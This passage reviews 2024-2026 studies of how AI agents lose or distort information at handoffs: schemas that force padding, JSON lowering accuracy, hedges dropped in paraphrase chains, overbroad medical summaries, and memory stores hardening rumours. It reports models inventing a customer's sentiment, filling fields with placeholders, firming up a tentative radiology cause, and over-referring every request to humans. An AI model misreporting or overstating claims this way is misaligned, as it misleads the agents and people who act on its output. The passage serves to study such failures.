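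Barali and Paudel tested eight open-weight models on documents with fewer items than the minimum. When the schema stated no number, 34.5% of lists were too long. Showing a minimum raised this to 55.4%. When the decoder enforced the minimum, 90.1% of outputs were padded lists, and allowing "N/A" as an entry reduced that to 51.0%. The escape value helped these models far more than it helped most of Usman's open-weight models, possibly in part because Barali and Paudel's prompt also told the model to use "N/A" when information was missing.

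Some remedies for padding made the results worse. When Qwen3.5-9B had to retry after seeing the validation error, its share of padded lists rose from 10% to 69%, because it could satisfy the check only by adding something. Telling models to list fewer items if there were fewer removed the padding on average, but the models then missed more of the true items.

This is the closest thing to a follow-up to *PhantomFill*. It covers newer open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, but no closed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of Usman's test on them. The 100% figure for GPT-5.5 is therefore a good reason to test a current model on one's own forms, but it doesn't reliably predict how that model will do.

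### Accuracy on questions that have answers

A format can also cause errors when the question has an answer. If a model could have solved a problem in prose but gets it wrong in JSON, the next agent receives a worse answer than the sender could have given.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) brought this possibility to wide attention, using models that are now old. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76% of a set of grade-school maths problems in ordinary text and 49% when it had to follow a JSON schema. The order of the fields was part of the problem. When asked to join the last letters of several words, the same model in JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning. In a classification task, however, Gemini 1.5 Flash was much better at picking one of 49 diseases when it answered in JSON mode, perhaps because the format limited it to the permitted answers.

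Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, investigated where such losses come from. They gave ten models competition maths, graduate science questions and logic puzzles, and asked for answers in free text, JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. For each structured format, they ran the same prompt with and without constrained decoding. Any loss without constrained decoding must come from the request for a format, and any further loss with it comes from the decoder.

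All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average, by between 0.9 and 6.6 percentage points without enforcement and between 2.3 and 8.7 with it. Requesting the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it in the decoder lowered it by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those 39 the effect was already present without enforcement.

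Models seem to make more mistakes when they have to give structured answers because they show less of their working. The structured answer was shorter than the free one in 71% of cases, typically by about 160 tokens. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the format had changed the length most, in either direction.

Three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did slightly better on average when the prompt asked for a format. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on the maths problems when the decoder forced it to write XML, because it filled the answer element with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

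*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports nearly the reverse for three small open-weight models. Asking for JSON barely lowered their scores, while enforcing a grammar lowered them by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a request for JSON alone lowered Qwen3-8B's maths score by 9.1 points. The results may differ because *Inference for Reasoning Models* used grade-school problems and Lee and colleagues used competition problems. A model can show less working on an easy problem and still solve it. Lee and colleagues did not test Llama, and its large loss means that it isn't safe to assume enforcing a grammar is harmless for an untested model.

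Enforcing a schema can also introduce errors when a model's output is already valid without it. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a very small model (1.5 billion parameters) turn meeting requests into calendar entries. When the prompt asked for JSON, the model produced a valid object every time and the right meeting in 91.5% of cases. With the same schema enforced, every object was still valid, but only 48% were right. Nearly all the errors were in the duration. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo became a 180-minute entry, which calendar software would accept.

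### A prose prompt as detailed as the schema

A long schema makes a long prompt, and long prompts can hurt accuracy by themselves. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, therefore added a control that earlier comparisons lacked. The JSON prompt required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, describe its approach and check every step, among other things. The control prompt required the same content in ordinary prose under headings. A third prompt just told the model to think step by step.

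| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

These are scores on hard competition maths. The detailed questions lowered Haiku's and GPT-4o mini's scores somewhat when the models answered in prose, and much more when they answered in JSON. Fan's explanation is that writing valid JSON and solving the problem compete for the same limited capacity, and that Sonnet, unlike the weaker models, has capacity to spare.

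Haiku's 28-point gap between prose and JSON arose mostly because its JSON answers ran out of room. Of those answers, 49% hit the length limit, and nearly all of the ones that did were wrong. When Fan quadrupled the limit, Haiku's JSON score rose from 52.5% to 84.0%, higher than its score for detailed prose in the table. GPT-4o mini's results support Fan's explanation better, since none of its answers hit the limit and raising it barely helped.

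The finding that Sonnet is unaffected is also uncertain. When Fan later reran the long JSON prompt in a related experiment, Sonnet's score fell from 93% to 60% and then 63%, while its scores in the other formats stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the systems that serve the model. That may be right, but the drop occurred only with the long schema, which is the condition in dispute.

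Fan also questions Lee and colleagues' conclusion that recent closed models no longer have the problem. When Claude Opus 4.7 answered in JSON, its score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition problems and by 4 points on graduate science questions. Neither drop is statistically significant alone. Pooling them gives a significant result, but Fan labels that analysis exploratory, and the result is no longer significant when a third test is added. These findings are a reason to test strong models on harder problems, but they don't yet show that such models lose accuracy.

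Scores depended heavily on the size of the schema. A short schema with a reasoning field followed by an answer field did not meaningfully lower scores for Haiku and GPT-4o mini. A schema with only an answer field left some models no room to reason, and GPT-4o's score fell from 56% to 17%.

This helps to explain why Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found almost no effect in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks in plain text, JSON, XML and YAML, and used statistical tests to separate the influence of the format from that of the instructions. Format had no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. Every format had room for reasoning as well as an answer, like Fan's short schema, which did GPT-4o no harm.

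The count of 48 scenarios makes the result look broader than it is, because it comes from 24 pairs of task and format, each judged at two thresholds of statistical significance. The five scenarios with an effect belong to three pairs, and in one of those the format improved the score. Finding no significant effect also doesn't show that there was none. On a test about running computer systems, GPT-4o scored 25% in plain text and 33% in JSON, which counted as no effect. Still, the study is a useful check on early warnings about structured output. Yuan and colleagues also describe a rebuttal by Will Kurt, who reran Tam and colleagues' datasets with more comparable prompts and found that structured generation improved the results.

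### Answering first and formatting second

If the harm comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, separating them should help. Tam and colleagues tried this in 2024 by having models answer in ordinary language and then convert the answer to the required format in a second step. Most models did about as well this way as when they answered only in plain text.

Lee and colleagues found the same with newer open-weight models. Compared with filling in the format directly, using two steps significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before writing the structured answer helped in 43 and hurt in 11. Fan's version, which put both steps in one prompt, recovered about 80% of the accuracy Haiku had lost and 87% of what GPT-4o mini had lost.

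The second step can use constrained decoding without much risk. Reddy and colleagues let a one-billion-parameter model write a free draft before enforcing the schema, which raised its share of answers that were both valid and correct on the maths problems from 15% to 39%. Nguyen and colleagues gave models the same free reasoning and then asked for the answer either as plain text or as JSON. Every model did at least as well with JSON. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, scored 86.8% with plain text and 89.6% with JSON, and enforcing the constraints raised the JSON score to 91.6%. Two separate calls use roughly twice as many tokens, so they take longer and cost more.

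This is strong evidence that a builder can get both a correct answer and a valid form, but it doesn't show that the form keeps the rest of the first answer. Suppose the first step produces "400 units, from the Rotterdam warehouse only" and the second turns it into a field with the number 400. That field would get full marks on an accuracy test. Similarly, if GPT-5.5 wrote in the first step that it had no replies to read, a closed list of sentiments in the second step would still have no place for that remark. Usman did not try the two-step method.

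Lee and colleagues' writing test suggests that converting text to a required format may itself lower its quality. They had five models produce writing and another model grade it. Asking for LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting, lowered the grades by 5 to 16 points. When the models wrote freely first and then converted the result, grades still fell by up to 7 points, and removing the markup before grading did not eliminate the loss. The grader scored general quality, so the test doesn't show whether any caveats were lost.

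### When every answer is acceptable

When a question has many good answers, the format can affect which one a model picks. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word", first in ordinary chat and then with a request to reply in JSON. The 44 models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5, so this is the most up-to-date comparison of formats for closed models.

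The models' answers varied less in JSON than in chat. When asked to pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 41% of the time in chat and 64% in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Enforcing the schema added almost nothing, so here too most of the effect came from asking for JSON. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean in chat but named it every time in JSON.

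The effect varied by model and format. When Parikh analysed each model separately, only six changed by a statistically significant amount, though all six, including GPT-5.6 Sol, moved towards the most common answers. Across all the prompts, two other data formats, YAML and CSV, had no reliable effect, and asking for the answer in square brackets made the models' answers slightly more varied.

If several agents answer in JSON, some of their agreement may come from the format. But Parikh's results concern word choice, where no evidence favors "serendipity" over another word. They do not show that JSON would make an agent abandon a minority conclusion it had based on evidence.

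### Nobody reads the answer

In all these experiments, a program or a judge scores the model's answer, and no other agent has to use it. The scores can therefore overstate or understate what is lost at a handoff.

Usman's test counts a failure when GPT-5.5 writes that a customer is "frustrated" without a transcript, regardless of what the receiving agent does with that field. If the receiver also has the ticket, it can see that there was no transcript and ignore the field, but if it has only the form, it may send an apology to a customer who was calling to say thank you. Similarly, the test counts an honest prose sentence about missing replies as a success, even if the next agent would have left it out of its own summary.

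A confidence field might have helped the receiver catch the made-up sentiment, but only if the number was low and the receiver acted on it. The maths problems each have one correct answer and seldom any condition worth passing on, so a model can score perfectly on them using a format that has no place for a blocker or a second reviewer's objection. To measure the loss of such information, an experiment needs a second agent that receives the message and has to act on it.

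## Experiments on prose passed from model to model

A fixed schema does no extra harm when it drops a hedge that prose would also have dropped. Several researchers have measured how much information survives when models rewrite ordinary prose or pass it along a chain. They found two separate failures. The sender sometimes deletes the hedge, and the receiver sometimes ignores a hedge that does arrive. Chu and Shen make a similar distinction between information missing from a message and evidence that the receiver fails to use.

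### A news article retold a hundred times

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, had instances of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash pass information from a news article down a chain. The first model received the 195-word article, invented for the experiment, about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. It was told to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". Each later model saw only the previous model's message and the same instruction. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran 100 chains of 100 steps each.

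On average, 8.8 of the 26 tracked details were left at the end. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, as the message shrank towards its final length of about 50 words. The city's name remained in every chain, and the cost of the project in most of them. Hedges had a half-life of one step, meaning that about half were gone after a single retelling. Quotations and percentages had half-lives of one to three steps.

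The figure for hedges is based on only two phrases, that the budget was "likely to increase" and that the mayor "acknowledged concerns" about other priorities. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that tentative claims end up as flat assertions, because the facts that the hedges modified often persisted. But the claims they tracked, including a councilman's objection that the timeline was unrealistic, also had a half-life of one step, so in many chains the whole objection probably disappeared along with its hedge. The receiver then never learns of the dissent, which is different from being misinformed by an objection that has lost only its hedge.

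In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara measured certainty directly. They wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight that gave the same facts in wording ranging from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 retellings, they all scored close to 4.4. The scores of the most hedged texts rose by up to 1.78 points, and those of the most assertive fell by up to 2.60.

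Gemini gave every text about the same moderate confidence rather than simply inflating certainty, so a receiver at the end of the chain could barely tell which claims had begun as speculation. Docker's ticket form loses similar information when it gives a clear case and a near-tie the same label, but nobody had imposed a format on Gemini.

Differences of opinion also faded. One text set out three views on data privacy and noted that each involved trade-offs. The final messages contained an average of 0.91 of the three views, and 59% still mentioned a trade-off. The count relied on keywords, so it may have missed views that had been reworded. In a further test, the argument that denser housing cuts emissions kept 34% of its content when it was passed on alone, but only 14% when it shared a message with three other arguments. An agent's minority view usually shares a message with the majority's,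 so it may also lose more content than it would alone.

Few real pipelines have 100 stages, but Gemini dropped hedges so early that the length of the chain hardly matters for that result. The instruction matters more, because it let Gemini leave out whatever it considered unimportant. The experiment therefore measured Gemini's judgement of importance as well as its ability to repeat what it read.

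### Certainty after a single rewrite

A stricter test is to tell a model to keep the meaning and then check whether the certainty has changed. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *From 'May' to 'Is'* with 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Half of the radiology sentences contained a hedge or a similar marker. Models either paraphrased each sentence or rewrote it for another audience, which was newspaper readers for the science and patients for the radiology.

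One radiology report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen3-8B's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause. A clinician who read only the paraphrase might start treating a condition that the radiologist had merely suggested.

GPT-5.4 mini compared each original with its rewrite, without being told which was which, and chose the more certain one. Belem and colleagues checked its judgments against those of 129 people. The people often disagreed, but the model's judgments matched their average view better than a typical individual's did. The rates for individual sentences are therefore rough, but good enough to compare models and tasks.

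| Model | Science as news: certainty changed | Science as news: became firmer | Radiology paraphrase: certainty changed | Radiology paraphrase: became firmer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 25.8% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 29.1% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

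Most models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them, but GPT-5.4 did the reverse when it wrote science news, weakening 31% of the findings and strengthening 15%. Larger models didn't reliably do better. Opus changed fewer news sentences than Haiku but nearly as many radiology sentences, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on news than a much smaller model from the same family.

Newspaper style explains part of the change, since reporters also drop hedges. Belem and colleagues ran the same comparison on news sentences that people had written about these findings and found that certainty had changed in 23.9% of them. That is well below any model's rate, although the journalists had more context and were not following the same instruction. When asked only to paraphrase scientific findings, the five models in the main test still changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64.0% of the sentences.

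When models repeatedly paraphrased scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first rewrite, but radiology claims kept getting firmer. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of the radiology claims after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Belem and colleagues point out that the radiology sentences had about three times as many markers of uncertainty per hundred words, so later rewrites still had hedges to remove, but they don't claim to have shown that this is the cause.

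When Belem and colleagues told the five models to preserve certainty, keep the meaning and add nothing unsupported, the average share of science paraphrases with altered certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. The models now strengthened and weakened claims about equally often, which removes the bias across a large collection of claims but doesn't help a receiver who has to act on one of them.

### Summaries that broaden a finding

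A summary can also lose a caveat while still sounding cautious. One medical abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on certain other treatments or none. It also reported that the drug had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the body mass index result, and described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

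In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it applied a result to a whole category without a quantity, put it in the present tense, or turned it into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. Among each model's summaries of those abstracts, 89 of Llama 3.3's had one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's, 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 19 of those by Claude 2, an older model.

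Peters and Chin-Yee also examined summaries that specialists had written for other doctors, covering 100 medical articles. These summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'.

However, a change of tense is weak evidence of a mistake. If a study has good evidence that coffee "did not" cause extra heartbeats, a summary saying that it "does not" may be fair. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge this and treat the original only as a baseline. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, calls their study careful but advises some skepticism about its conclusions. The dulaglutide summary is a more serious failure because a doctor could prescribe differently after reading it.

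Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies made the summaries worse, nearly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion. Belem and colleagues' more specific instruction to preserve certainty did help, so prompts may work better when they specify what to preserve. Advice about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, also conflicts. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at temperature zero, but Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty there. The two studies measured different faults, so lowering the temperature could reduce one and increase the other.

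All the models in the 2025 study are now old. The closest newer evidence comes from Belem and colleagues, who had Llama 3.3 and four more recent models process 500 complete abstracts. Among the claims that remained, 15% to 25% had changed in certainty, and increases were between 3 and 11 times as common as decreases. Omitted claims weren't counted, so the rate leaves out caveats that disappeared entirely. Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended Claude for summaries because its models stayed closest to the originals. In the newer test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest ratio of increases to decreases of the five models, although this test measured the certainty of claims rather than their breadth.

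*Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that language models gave higher ratings than laypeople or experts to scientific conclusions, including unquantified ones like "parental warmth is protective". This may explain the broad summaries, because a model that treats "in this sample" and "in general" as nearly equivalent may drop the first phrase.

### What reaches a human at the end

At the end of Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, a final model rewrote the hundredth message for a human reader, and the average number of surviving details rose from 8.7 to 8.8. It could hardly have risen more, because the final model had only that message and could have restored missing details only by guessing.

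Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each kind of text to read either the original or the final version. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, and readers of the retold one answered 42%. Most of the second group knew what the project cost and how many residents supported it, but only 1% could identify the councilman who had objected. They noticed that something was missing and rated the article as less informative.

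Readers of the sweetener texts had no such warning. They rated the retold version of a hedged text more credible than the original, by 4.42 to 3.78 on a seven-point scale, and its level of confidence more appropriate. Retelling an assertive text also raised its credibility. Part of the reason may be that the originals were badly written on purpose. The most hedged had phrases like "merely hypothetical" and the most assertive had phrases like "absolute and supreme", so almost any sensible edit might have improved the ratings. The result still shows that readers will trust a text more without its hedges if it reads better.

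Rewriting a model's message for a human can also distort it. Ghafouri and Ferrara had models retell an anxious social media post about a new job and a move to Seattle. After 100 steps, 96% of the messages still sounded mainly anxious. After a single final rewrite for a human, 27% did, and more than half had become hopeful. The result may not apply to safety warnings, but a builder whose agents report risks should check the last message separately from those before it.

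### Memory stores and ignored labels

Agents also pass work to their own later sessions through memory stores, software that saves statements from a conversation for use days or weeks afterwards. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two memory stores, mem0 and LangMem, which use a language model to turn conversations into short facts.

In one scenario, somebody mentioned early in a long conversation that a colleague, Alice, was an administrator. Her access was later reduced. Both products updated their records if the conversation included the change. If the change happened elsewhere, both kept a record that Alice had been promoted to administrator, with no sign that it might be out of date. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then approved 69% of her access requests with one product's memory and 75% with the other's, including every request above her real access level. These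 percentages are rough because each condition had only four conversations, with four requests each.

Rewriting, not storage itself, removed the doubt. In a separate comparison of ten hedged remarks, both products turned all ten into firm facts, while a plain store that saved each remark word for word did this to none.

Kwon next tested what happens when the agent does see the doubt. This time the prompt itself, rather than a store, contained a false statement that Alice was an administrator, in various wordings, and the agent had to decide whether to approve her requests. The table shows how often five models wrongly approved one.

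| Wording | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A firm statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" an administrator | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| A rumour that she is one | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Tentative wording had a large effect on every model, though older models such as GPT-4o mini still approved many requests when the supporting claim was qualified with "probably". Naming a source made little difference, since most models acted on "a user states" as readily as on a plain assertion. Most also treated "reportedly" almost like a firm statement.

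In a related test, Kwon kept the confident sentence and added a note that it had been recorded earlier and not reconciled, but this worked less well. Without the note, every model wrongly approved 77% of requests. With it, the rate fell to 18% for Sonnet, 33% for Haiku and 71% for Llama, but stayed at 77% for GPT-4o mini and Qwen. Kwon concludes that a memory should keep the original tentative phrasing, because models respond to how confident a sentence sounds and often overlook a note attached to it.

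The advice is sensible, but the evidence that a caveat works better inside the claim than in a label beside it is mixed. "Recorded but never verified" stopped nearly all the wrong approvals when it was part of the claim, while a label with a similar meaning failed. The position may have made the difference, or "never verified" may be clearer than "not reconciled". Testing the same words in both positions would show whether position matters.

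When Kwon strengthened the warning and told the models not to trust the memory, they referred every request to a human, even when the memory was correct. By contrast, three models that could look Alice up in a staff directory made no wrong approvals and referred no requests. The directory was always right, unlike real ones, but the test shows that a receiver that doubts what it was told can still decide well if it has some way to check.

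### Notes written from notes

Hedges and caveats convey what the sender already knows, but a long project also produces observations that nobody understands yet. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how well agents pass on such observations, using 56 small puzzle worlds with hidden rules. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The agent has to work out that two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials, and which button starts a countdown.

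An agent plays one "life" at a time and scores up to five marks. A life ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or breaks a fatal rule. The next life has the same rules but a different starting position. None of the six models averaged more than 2.21 marks without any information, but all six averaged at least 4.61 when given a note of at most 300 characters that stated the rules. So a note this short can hold what an agent needs, if its writer knows the rules.

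Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered them all with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain passed the next a 300-character note, based on its own life and the note it had received. All six models learned less in the chain. For most of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth life.

Two further versions of the chain show where the loss came from. In one, the agent still received only 300 characters, but the writer of each note could read the record of every earlier life. In the other, each new agent received that whole record and no note. These are the average marks for GPT-6.1 Sol in lives five to eight, on the ten worlds where its chain had lost the most:

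| What the playing agent has | Average marks |
| --- | --- |
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all earlier lives | 4.24 |

The gap between the single agent and the ordinary chain is 4.24 − 1.65 = 2.59 marks. It divides into three parts:

2.59 = 1.82 (writing notes from notes) + 0.82 (fitting the record into one note) − 0.05 (changing the agent)

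A fresh agent with the full record did as well as one that had gone through the events, so changing the agent caused no loss. Compressing the record once caused some of the loss, but about 70% came from basing each note on the previous one. That share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Choosing the worst ten worlds exaggerates the loss. Over all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 0.64 marks, and writing from the record recovered 0.39 of that.

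The notes suggest why. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes contained a correct rule, the next note kept it 89% of the time, but when a rule was missing, the next note supplied it only 14% of the time. An agent can discover some rules only by comparing several lives, and earlier agents had left the observations it would need out of their notes. They could not have known that those observations would matter, just as the agent with the maintenance manual in Chu and Shen's experiment could not know which error code its colleague would see.

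Changing the writers' instructions had almost no effect, whether Liu asked them to revise the inherited note, record their evidence or keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. GPT-6.1 Sol's average did rise, to 3.83, when an ordinary note could run to 1,500 characters, probably because the extra space let it carry raw observations as well as conclusions. Liu recommends keeping the full record outside the agent's working text and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. This takes more storage and reading time but doesn't lengthen the next agent's message.

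### Wrong figures that become harder to spot

Losing the evidence also makes it harder to catch mistakes. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a pipeline of four agents to answer questions about company accounts. A researcher, the only agent that saw the accounts, extracted figures from them. An analyst then calculated changes, a writer turned them into a report, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency.

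Singh and Pawar changed 346 figures after the first stage and tracked them through the later ones. In their example, a company's costs were $63.1 billion, but the researcher's output gives $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates a rise from the wrong figure, the writer attributes it to supply problems, and the reviewer approves an internally consistent report. GPT-4o, which like the reviewer had no access to the accounts, flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final report.

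Part of that fall may have come from wrong figures dropping out of the text rather than errors becoming better hidden, because the percentages are shares of all the planted errors. In a related run with another model and no checks, 60.7% of the planted errors were still in the final report. A wrong figure does no harm once it is gone, but the conclusion the analyst drew from it may remain.

Checking early worked much better. When a program compared the figures with the source at every handoff and passed on corrections, 16.2% of the errors reached the final report, and the first check caught nearly all the errors that the program found. With a single check at the end, 58.4% reached the final report. The design favoured early checks, because no agent remained to correct the report after the final check. Even so, errors are easiest to find at the first handoff, where the figure still appears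 on its own and a program can match it against the accounts.

### How closely retelling resembles agent work

An agent on a real job usually knows what the next agent is supposed to do, which should help it choose what to keep. It can often reread a source, and its message may pass through only two or three handoffs. Gemini had none of these advantages when it retold the library article, so the 34% survival rate after 100 steps is a poor estimate for working pipelines.

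Single rewrites are a better guide, because agents paraphrase and summarise constantly. Belem and colleagues found that fairly recent models changed the certainty of sentences in one step. But the sentences came without context, no agent had to act on the result, and many of the changes may have been too slight to alter a decision. Kwon and Liu measured decisions and actions, but in artificial settings. Liu doesn't claim that the loss would be the same size in real work such as software engineering, and the access agent in Kwon's test had only one memory to work from.

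Agents could also lose more information in real jobs than in these tests. A subagent reporting on dozens of files must cut far more than a model retelling 195 words, and the caveats may be scattered across all those files.

None of the six studies tracked a blocker such as "do not merge until someone explains the failure". A model might well treat such a sentence as important and keep it even when it drops a word like "likely". The closest equivalent is in Liu's worlds, where some hidden rules concern actions that end the game. The notes recorded these rules no better than the others, but the agents had to discover them, whereas a reviewer states a blocker outright.

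## Experiments that compare lists, structured notes and prose at the handoff

Most of the relay experiments varied how often models rewrote a piece of prose. To compare forms with prose, several groups in 2026 instead varied the layout of the message at a handoff and scored what the next agent did with it. They used maths problems, interrupted programming jobs and office requests that needed approval, and neither forms nor prose did consistently better.

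### Solving a problem from another stage's notes

In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the same chain of model calls on the same maths problems in two ways. In the strict version, each stage after the first received only the previous stage's message. In the other, each of these stages also received the original problem, a step they call re-grounding. The model, stages, instructions and length limit stayed the same, so the difference in accuracy shows how much the chain lost by relying on messages alone.

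The main chain has four stages. The first lists the quantities and the question, a later one writes the arithmetic expressions, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format. The largest loss was 40.5 percentage points, for Google's open-weight model gemma-3-12B. It solved 15.0% of the problems from MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, in the strict version and 55.5% with re-grounding.

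Bu and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on 200 problems each from MATH-500 and GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems rewritten to be harder. Of the 20 models they could compare at the same length limit, 17 scored statistically significantly lower on MATH-500 and 16 on GSM-Hard.

Re-grounding also makes the prompt longer, which might have helped by itself. To check, Bu and colleagues gave three models a copy of each GSM-Hard problem with the same layout and word count, but with at most one word visible and the rest replaced by blanks. These copies recovered none of the loss. Copies with half the words visible recovered almost none of it, and copies with three quarters visible recovered between 15% and 40%. One would expect this if a maths problem with one condition missing is often as hard to solve as one with several missing.

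A single call that saw the problem and reasoned through to the answer did better than either version of the chain. With a single call, gemma-3-12B scored 79.5%, and the re-grounded version beat the single call in only 17 of 104 runs of the four-stage chain. Splitting these problems therefore had no benefit to offset the loss. Builders usually split a job for other reasons, such as its length or the need for different tools, and they can't always use a single call instead.

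### What the message keeps and how it is laid out

To find out what caused the loss, Bu and colleagues varied two phrases in one stage's instruction in a three-stage chain. The first phrase set the content the stage had to pass on, either "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked" or those things plus "every relationship stated between them". The second phrase set the layout, either "a clean structured list" or "a plain-prose restatement in your own words".

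The table shows how many points gemma-3-12B lost on MATH-500 with each combination.

| What the stage had to keep | Prose | List |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

A made-up problem shows what can go wrong in the bottom right corner. Ann has three more than twice as many coins as Ben, and together they have 27. How many does Ann have? A list of the quantities might be "3; 2; 27; find Ann's coins", which isn't enough to solve the problem. If the list also includes the equations "Ann = 2 × Ben + 3" and "Ann + Ben = 27", the answer of 19 follows easily.

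A list can hold relationships well when the instruction asks for them. In that case, the list lost only 2.5 points more than prose, compared with 25 points more when the instruction didn't ask. This is likely because prose tends to include the relationships either way. It is awkward to put "three", "twice" and "27" into sentences without saying how they relate, whereas a list can present them without any connecting words.

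This model is an extreme case. Across the nine models that ran all four combinations on MATH-500, leaving out the relationships clause lowered scores by 6.3 points on average, and using a list instead of prose lowered them by 5.2. Layout therefore mattered almost as much as content, but less consistently, since all nine models did worse without the clause and seven did worse with a list. Combining the two changes added a further penalty of 11.25 points for gemma-3-12B, by Bu and colleagues' measure, but 3 points or less for each of the three newest models.

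On GSM-Hard, the effect of layout was within 5 points of zero for three of the four models tested. Bu and colleagues had predicted that the loss from content would be at least 8 points there and at least twice the loss from layout, but this held for one model at most. Perhaps scores fall less on school math problems because a label such as "price per ticket" already suggests what to do with the number beside it.

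Adding the clause "every relationship stated between them" helps even when the output stays a list, which is the most useful finding for a builder. It reduced the loss for all nine models on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard. The fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, lost 2 points with or without it.

The phrase "numerical quantities" also caused some of the loss. A competition problem may depend on a triangle being isosceles or a number being prime, and a model asked for numerical quantities may leave that out. When Bu and colleagues rewrote the three-stage instructions without mathematical vocabulary, the condensed list's loss on MATH-500 shrank by 11.5 to 35.0 points on the seven models that had a loss. Much of the 36.5-point loss therefore seems to come from a poor description of what to list. But similar rewording did not help in a four-stage chain, where gemma-3-12B lost 45.0 points with the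 new wording and 35.5 with the old.

These lists were ordinary text that no software had to parse, so they are evidence about schemas only by analogy. The analogy is close, because a schema with one field for quantities and one for the question would force every message into the condensed list format, whatever the problem.

### Where to show the problem again

Re-grounding every stage lengthens every prompt, so a builder might want to re-ground only one. The earliest seems the natural choice because every later stage depends on it. Bu and colleagues tested this with a three-stage chain. The first stage restated the problem in full, the second condensed it into a list, and the third solved it. The loss therefore occurred between the second stage and the third.

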